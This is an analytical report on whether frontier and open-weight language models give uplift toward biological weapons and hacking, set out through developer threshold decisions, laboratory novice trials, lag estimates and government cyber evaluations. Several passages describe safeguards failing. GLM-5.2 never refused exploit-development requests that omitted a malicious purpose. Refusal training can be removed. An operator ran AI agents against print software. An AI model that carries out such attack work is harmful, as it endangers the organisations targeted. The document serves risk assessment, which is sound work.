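Sceptics can fairly point out that every one of these decisions was a company's judgement about its own product, mostly based on written tests. Ho and Berg, who doubted that such tests were strong evidence of danger, published their review only weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Human trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers, and in July only Anthropic had an entry. (Meta had none, despite its trial of Llama 3.1.)

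Anthropic also withheld certain key thresholds and results, and Google withheld its experts' estimates. There are good security reasons for this, but without these figures outsiders cannot check whether another team would have made the same decision.

A company may also benefit from a frightening announcement, because it advertises the model's capabilities and can strengthen the case for rules that burden competitors. Press coverage can make the finding sound firmer than it was. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* opens with a warning from Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models might help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic, but the plans in the company's trial all had critical failures.

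But companies have reasons to understate the danger too. Stronger safeguards cost money, sometimes block legitimate researchers and can delay a release. Anthropic could have pointed to its own 2.8 limit and released Opus 4 with the usual protections. Commercial interest could push these decisions either way, so we can't use it to judge whether the decisions were right.

Anthropic answered the sceptics in September 2025 in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*. It agreed that written plans are imperfect proxies for real attacks and described a catastrophe as unlikely. Its staff disagreed about the size of the risk, and a small laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no uplift. But Anthropic argued that the planning trial shows a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does, and that a pandemic would be so harmful that even a small chance of one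 justifies precautions. It also wanted to practise using the new protections before it needed them.

Anthropic contrasts its results with a 2023 study that found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, and attributes the change to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models in RAND's study of that period often refused to help, while Anthropic's participants had a version without safeguards. Some of the difference may therefore come from the refusals.

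The developers' inability to rule out dangerous capabilities was a good reason to add safeguards to closed models, since they could remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. It is much weaker as evidence that the models were dangerous, because whether a developer can rule out a danger depends on the quality of its tests as well as on what the model can do. The same uncertainty would be a stronger reason to delay publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

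### The models of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had met CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones. Anthropic applied protections for both. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had scored 57.4% on the VCT, more than twice the expert average, according to the summary *RSP Evaluations*. In a virology planning trial, plans by people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

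## Whether written instructions are enough: dialogues and laboratory trials

RAND published the strongest claim that an open-weight model from 2024 was already dangerous. Brent and McKelvey asked Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in written conversations, how to produce a live virus in a laboratory. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that all three models could already help a motivated user develop a biological weapon, but nobody tried to follow the instructions. When other researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, those with newer and stronger models completed the work no more often than those with only the internet.

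### What the conversations can show

Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that, compared with internet access, publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack. They added that information is only one part of the problem, because an attacker must also make and release a biological agent to harm anyone.

Six months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed such claims in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that they rely on benchmarks that overlook how a model can help both beginners and people with some skill. They listed "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that someone can explain in words, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures.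 They then looked for these elements in the three models' answers.

The study had no control group, so it could not measure uplift. This is a serious gap because Brent and McKelvey also cited earlier attempts to write down how to construct pathogens as evidence that text can convey such work. If good written guidance already existed, they needed to show that a novice would do better with Llama's version.

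They also asked the questions and judged the answers themselves, a weakness their study shares with the researchers' follow-up questions in the Llama 2 exercise. For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) at least recruited 15 experts to grade an unnamed open model's answers, but nobody tried to act on those answers either.

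The conversations suggest that Llama 3.1 explained laboratory work nearly as well as the closed models of its time, since Brent and McKelvey reached the same conclusion about all three. Whether that made Llama dangerous depends on how much a good explanation helps someone who has never done the work.

### Can people write down a skill?

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that scientists depend on explicit methods and also on know-how passed on through practice and tradition. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper counts knowledge as tacit only until someone puts it into words. They therefore want to break the supposed barrier of tacit knowledge into separate abilities and check which ones a model can explain.

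This approach can show that some supposedly tacit skills are easy to explain, but not that the instructions cover everything important, because it only examines what the model has written. If a novice would fail because of something nobody thought to mention, an expert reading the model's answer may not notice the omission.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 after teaching himself the chemistry from online sources. He had no real scientific training, and he had to choose between alternatives and handle unexpected problems. They claim that his work was much more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

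Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills without a teacher. But he did it without a language model, which suggests that such a person might not need one. A single success is also weak evidence of how often people fail, because those who give up rarely publish an account.

Chemistry may also be more forgiving than biology. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera points out that a tiny impurity rarely matters in a chemical reaction, but a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately sometimes takes students more than 50 attempts. A reader with laboratory experience called this a slight exaggeration, because most of the work needs only basic coordination and first-year college knowledge.

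Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses the history of state weapons programmes to argue the opposite. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples for a weapon designed elsewhere, but took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until the weapon's designers came to work with them, and they then had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that teams hold some knowledge that no single member has, and that a novice cannot tell whether a model's advice is right.

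The Soviet example is a strong objection to the idea that instructions work equally well everywhere. It is less useful for judging a lone attacker, because the plant made a weapon for an army. Neither Breivik nor the Soviet plant settles how far ordinary beginners would get in a biology laboratory, or whether a language model would get them further than the internet would. Researchers can test both questions directly with harmless work.

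### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many of them knew some theory.

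The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

Participants could work for four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a short statement of each goal, but no instructions and no teacher. They also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

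| Outcome | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Average forecast for all three tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). Biology experts and experienced forecasters had expected the models to more than double the completion rate.

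The models may have helped people to grow cells. The p-value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for the 128 who attended regularly. Both come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05 for the regular attenders. The researchers also tested several other tasks, which made a chance finding more likely. This is moderate evidence of a real effect on one task.

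### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Only nine people completed all three tasks, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the model cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

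A standard approximation for small counts gives a 95% interval for the difference in success rates that runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. The forecasters had expected a gain of 15 points, well outside that range. The trial could have missed a large relative improvement in a small chance of success, but it makes a large absolute improvement unlikely, at least for beginners working under these conditions.

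Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model to combine the results of all five tasks in the study, including a preliminary one on measuring liquids and a final one on measuring genetic material. The model let the results of each task inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

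The same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three tasks, less than one might expect if a gain of this size compounded across them. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that ratio implies that 8.7% would succeed with language models, or about two more per hundred people. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

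There are clearer signs that the models helped people get started. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that the models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

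Getting further in eight weeks could matter to someone who has more time. A person who has reached the last step may need only another month, while someone who never worked out how to begin may need much longer. The trial ended too soon to show whether those who got further would have gone on to complete more of the work.

### What the trial means for tacit knowledge

These results give each side of the dispute some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because biologists usually learn it by working beside someone experienced. Five people completed all three tasks without a language model. Brent and McKelvey are therefore right that people without formal training can sometimes do this kind of work.

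But those five people's success also weakens the claim that the models are dangerous. If some novices can succeed using ordinary websites and videos, a model adds much risk only if it noticeably increases the number who succeed.

The models were also less helpful with written information than the RAND paper would suggest. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the correct fragments and materials, which mostly requires explicit knowledge, but the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but their requests were correct about as often.

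Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the view that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy equipment and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. But it was also harder in that participants could not study at home, post questions on forums or ask anyone for help. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members make the models being tested. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before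 the work began.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

A smaller trial used a model closer in age to the open-weight models of 2024. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use o1, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. Each had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

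On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have o1. A difference this large often arises by chance in such small groups (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.52). The results after a second attempt are unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four people with o1 and three in the internet group had succeeded by then, but they describe only one additional success in the internet group, which would make two.

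Experts also helped participants who got stuck. This let the researchers observe every stage of the work, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what a person could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and suggest that future trials focus on how models help people, since few trials will be large enough for statistical tests.

The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use sound and video, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. They found that o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Detail that an expert might have praised left beginners at the bench searching for the one sentence that mattered.

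### Large gains on a screen

People with similar models did far better when the work took place on a computer. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups:

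odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. The paper reports a rise from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices' accuracy increased by a factor of roughly three and a half. This is still a large effect, and the interval excludes the possibility that the models made no difference.

Novices with models also beat the experts on a separate set of questions about human pathogens, as they had on the virology test. They scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices with the internet alone. On one programming task, models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%.

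The participants were less good at knowing when they were right. When people with models were completely confident in an answer, they were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models, so the models improved their judgement a little. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, because a single one can ruin a week's work without any sign of what went wrong.

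### Better plans in some trials

Studies of written attack plans give mixed results. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, novices wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues collected plans involving four types of weapon from 527 participants, and the model they tested helped least with the plans for biological weapons.

The experts in the 2026 study rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological plans, compared with 69% of the chemical plans. They doubted that the biological plans would work, and the more sceptical of the two expert panels put the average chance of a successful release at 7% and of mass casualties at 2.6%. Nobody carried out the plans, so these figures are opinions, useful mainly for comparing one type of weapon with another.

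Anthropic and Amazon tested different models and judged improvement by different rules. Amazon had about five times as many people in each biological group, so its result is less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 gave no help.

Both studies used closed models. Meta's planning trial of Llama 3.1 and RAND's 2024 study of two unnamed models found no significant uplift, but neither could rule out effects too small for it to detect.

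### Why computer tests and laboratory work gave different results

The computer-based study and the laboratory trial both gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so their results must differ mainly because of the tasks, comparison groups and participants, not the choice of models.

On a written test, a novice can copy the model's answer without understanding it, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone in a laboratory has to turn the answer into a series of actions, and even a good answer won't help if they asked the wrong question. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks hide this problem because experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner would often not know how to ask them.

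The internet was also less help on SecureBio's virology test than in the laboratory. The test leaves out anything a web search can answer, so people with only the internet were bound to score badly, and any model that knew the answers would appear to give enormous uplift. The laboratory tasks used ordinary techniques that are widely explained and demonstrated online. When the computer-based study gave everyone the main scientific paper for one long virology task, the advantage of having a model disappeared on that task too.

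Helping people with the early stages of a procedure also does little to increase the number who finish if most fail at a later stage. The laboratory trial shows a similar pattern. Participants progressed faster through the early steps, but there was no clear increase in completed work.

Finally, some people in the computer-based study had worked on evaluating language models, and the laboratory participants seem to have used the models less skilfully. Two-fifths of the laboratory participants never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask whether cells look healthy. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

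### From closed models in 2025 to open models in 2024

Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 would probably have helped novices in the laboratory even less than the closed models of mid-2025, which gave them no clear advantage. The closed models knew more, reasoned better and made fewer mistakes about experiments, so any upper limit on their benefit is very probably an upper limit for the older open models too. For beginners like those in Boston, that limit is a gain of about 7 percentage points in the rate of completing all three tasks.

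As with the earlier trials of GPT-4, an upper limit doesn't show that weaker models had no effect. If o3 and Opus 4 raised a novice's chance of success by 40%, Llama might have raised it by 10% or 20%, and no trial of this size could have detected that. The effect could also have been negative, since a less reliable model would have misled more people.

Refusals probably did not distort the laboratory result much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI normally run automated filters to block dangerous conversations, but Hong and colleagues used the models without these filters, and all the tasks were harmless. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The laboratory trial tested how useful the answers were once people had them, which is also what matters for an open model without refusals.

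The participants used the models poorly, which creates a bigger uncertainty. Someone who spends a year learning how to question a model, check its answers against papers and photograph each experiment could get more out of it than a student with four hours of training. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also did not test better software around the models or models specially trained for biology. An attacker could have built such software around an open-weight model and trained the model further on biology, although OpenAI's attempt to do this with gpt-oss hardly improved its troubleshooting.

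Small effects can still matter when the possible harm is very large. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti, who was also a senior author on the laboratory trial, multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by estimates of how many would try, how many would avoid being stopped and how many attacks would spread. Without help from advanced AI, the result is 0.15% a year. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack, the figure would rise to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

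The laboratory result is below that level of concern. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of 10 percentage points, while the upper end of the trial's interval is about 7, and the trial's tasks were simpler than the real work. But a smaller gain would still do harm. If models made 1.42 times as many people capable of such an attack and nothing else changed, the annual chance in Righetti's model would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21%, adding roughly 800 expected deaths a year.

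That calculation is very crude. Righetti's 90% range for the starting figure runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so the uncertainty about the existing risk is far larger than the change from 0.15% to 0.21%. The ratio of 1.42 also comes from closed models released after 2024, and the open models from 2024 would presumably have added less. Still, the calculation shows why "no significant uplift" among a few dozen students is not enough to dismiss the risk from millions of users.

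The inference is weakest for people who already have some training. Neither laboratory trial included experienced biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one unfamiliar technique. Righetti estimates that about 20% of biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience could already synthesise a virus, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates. There are far fewer such biologists, but each has much less left to learn. Brent and McKelvey's complaint that safety tests neglect skilled users therefore applies as much to the laboratory trials as to the benchmarks they criticised.

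## How soon open models caught up

The closed models that worried their developers in 2025 did not stay ahead for long. Estimates of how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one range from about two months to a year. Subtracting that lag from December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was released, shows which closed model the best open one equalled. This comparison is useful because developers tested their closed models far more thoroughly than anyone tested DeepSeek V3. Adding the lag to May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was released, gives a rough date by which open models should have matched it.

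### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take the best open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that did at least as well. If the score is *s*, today is day *t*, and *T*(*s*) is the first day on which the public could use a closed model with a score of *s* or more, then

lag = *t* − *T*(*s*).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index that combines many tests. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same score. No stronger open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on the day of a release is therefore shorter than the average over the months that follow. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

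The method counts only models the public can use. As Raschka points out, AI companies may have had equally good private models earlier, in which case their real lead was longer.

### The estimates

Epoch AI first estimated, in a 2024 study, that open models took about a year to catch up. Its October 2025 and May 2026 estimates used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. For hacking, the main sources are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

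| Measured by | Field | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability | 2024 | about a year |
| Epoch AI | general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| UK AISI | hacking | open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
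| Lee and Barry | hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the fall in the lag from a year to three months may come from the change of method. By Raschka's index, the lag was already short in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it, exactly the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since the release of o1-preview.

### One model, four different lags

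The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several groups assessed it within weeks of each other, and their results show how much the choice of test matters.

- The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a commercial index of general ability and matched it to GPT-5.4, from 3.4 months earlier.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its general ability level with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.
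- In hacking, CAISI put it level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.
- On long simulated attacks, UK AISI found that it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier.

Public tests can make an open model look closer to the leading models than it is. The questions circulate online, so a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. On the public test GPQA, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had placed its programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Training on test questions may not be the only reason the gap was larger on the private test, since GPQA is now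 too easy to separate strong models.

The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than overall.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason an open model might do worse in hacking. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of a Claude model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained this way would see few good examples of hacking. The accusation is unproven, but if the explanation is right, it should also apply to biological weapons, which Anthropic filters too. A general index would then understate the lag in biological weapons, the field that matters most here.

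### The best open model of December 2024

DeepSeek V3 was the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 figures, it scored 132.3, almost the same as the September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.2). It scored between the June 2024 and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 and 133.6). V3 was therefore about three months behind.

An estimate by yaroslavvb put V3 much further back, level with Claude 3 Opus from 9.8 months earlier, which was the widest gap in the series. Epoch AI's match is probably better, because yaroslavvb's estimate relies on an index that uses the hard tests of 2026, on which older models score too low to be ranked reliably. Epoch AI's match is also more cautious, because it implies that V3 was more capable.

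Developers and outside testers had examined those closed models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the median virologist on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Even so, Anthropic did not think that either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, needed stronger protections.

If V3 was no better at biology than the models it matched overall, it was below the level at which any developer had raised an alarm. That assumption could be wrong, because an average over many tests can hide a strength or weakness in virology. But to reach that level, V3 would have needed to be unusually good at biology for its general ability, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that it was.

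### When open models should have matched Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its biological threshold. By Epoch AI's figure of a three- or four-month lag, an open-weight model should have caught up in late August or late September 2025. The lag for hacking, 6 to 10 months, puts the date between November 2025 and March 2026, and the old estimate of a year puts it in May 2026.

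Open models soon caught up with Opus 4 in general ability. In Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, Opus 4 scored 143.4. DeepSeek's R1-0528, released six days after Opus 4, scored 142.2, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 released in July scored 145.8. All these scores have wide margins of error. In the October 2025 figures, R1-0528 was slightly ahead of Opus 4, by 139.6 to 138.3.

The longer lag fits the hacking results better. In US government tests, gpt-oss, released in August 2025, narrowly beat Opus 4 on Cybench but was far behind it on CVE-Bench. In November, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. NIST found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking.

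It is harder to tell when open models caught up in biology. Anthropic saw no "materially new" risk in R1-0528 but could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities in Opus 4, even though the two models have almost the same general score. Anthropic may have asked different questions about them, since its judgement about R1-0528 concerned marginal risk. Or Opus 4 may have been better at biology than its general score suggests.

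OpenAI's tests for the release of gpt-oss support the second explanation, although they compared open models with o3, released the month before Opus 4, rather than with Opus 4. By summer 2025, the open models R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 had roughly caught up with o3 on written questions about biological threats. But they scored only about 40% to 60% as high as o3 on laboratory troubleshooting, which involves working out why an experiment failed.

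The most direct check would be to repeat Anthropic's planning trial with an open-weight model from late 2025. No official evaluation did this. NIST's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, covered hacking, software, science and mathematics.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, 8 points above Opus 4 and slightly above GPT-5. That lead over Opus 4 is large enough to conclude, even without such a trial, that an open-weight model had very probably matched Opus 4's usefulness in biology by then. This was about a year after Opus 4's release and at least 15 months after the end of 2024.

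### What official testers found in 2026

The British and American governments focused on hacking. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The institute also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. It estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. UK AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

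The low cost of running some open models adds to the concern. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, did better than GLM-5.2. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was wider on 41 recent flaws in the software Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages. The strongest models gained the most serious kind of control on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

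The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could defeat a well-defended target, which OpenAI's "High" threshold requires. Kimi K3 is still far more capable than the open models of 2024, which could sometimes break into a single easy practice machine.

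Safeguards did little to stop these models from attempting to develop attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most questions that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on ten real flaws without stating one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks either. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, but an attacker could remove that training.

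### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. The delay was a temporary precaution. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before they can use the versions most capable of hacking.

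Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on a test of exploiting them. Lee and Barry, using a broader index, estimate that the same model is six to seven months behind. A developer's best result can therefore make an open model look more advanced than a broader index does.

Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on a realistic task. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before all users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In 2024, the open models in Fang and colleagues' experiment could not exploit any of 15 known flaws, even when given a description of each one.

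The newest result, from December, is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, although neither completed the hardest. The institute concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same, while the level of ability that anyone can download had risen. The danger from open models can therefore grow even if they remain a few months behind.

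### Has any open model crossed a biological threshold?

None of these assessments found that an open-weight model had crossed a biological threshold, but hardly any of them could have found this. OpenAI's advisers judged gpt-oss below "High" even after malicious fine-tuning, and Anthropic was not alarmed by two versions of DeepSeek R1, but all of these models date from 2025.

There is little official evidence on the much stronger models of 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, and UK AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its results. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave convincing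 but false answers could have got the same result.

The missing tests matter more in late 2026 than they did a year earlier. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had met the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, now matches Mythos 5 in hacking and a later Claude model on Raschka's general index. If its ability in biology has improved as much, it may already have reached Anthropic's threshold. The gap in laboratory troubleshooting in 2025 is a reason to doubt that it has, but testing the weights would give much better evidence than an estimate based on how far open models usually lag.

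### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had immediately been released with open weights. Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed Anthropic that April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 was by then about as capable, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of new harm. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

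Lambert was answering strong warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would be able to choose from unknown flaws in almost all software.

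Later in October, researchers disclosed serious flaws in one widely used program after another, and people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

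Lambert uses the Firefox experiment to argue that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. This is true, but criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, so the model may have done the hardest part of the attack.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, agreed that the hacks had not yet caused major damage, but said this was because friendly researchers had carried out most of the important ones. Mowshowitz thought the world was living on "borrowed time". If that is right, a quiet month or two after GLM-5.3's release shows little about what will happen when more criminals learn to use it.

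At least one criminal has apparently already used an open-weight model on a large scale, though not necessarily GLM-5.3. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, in which a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap model and exploited flaws that had been public for only four days.

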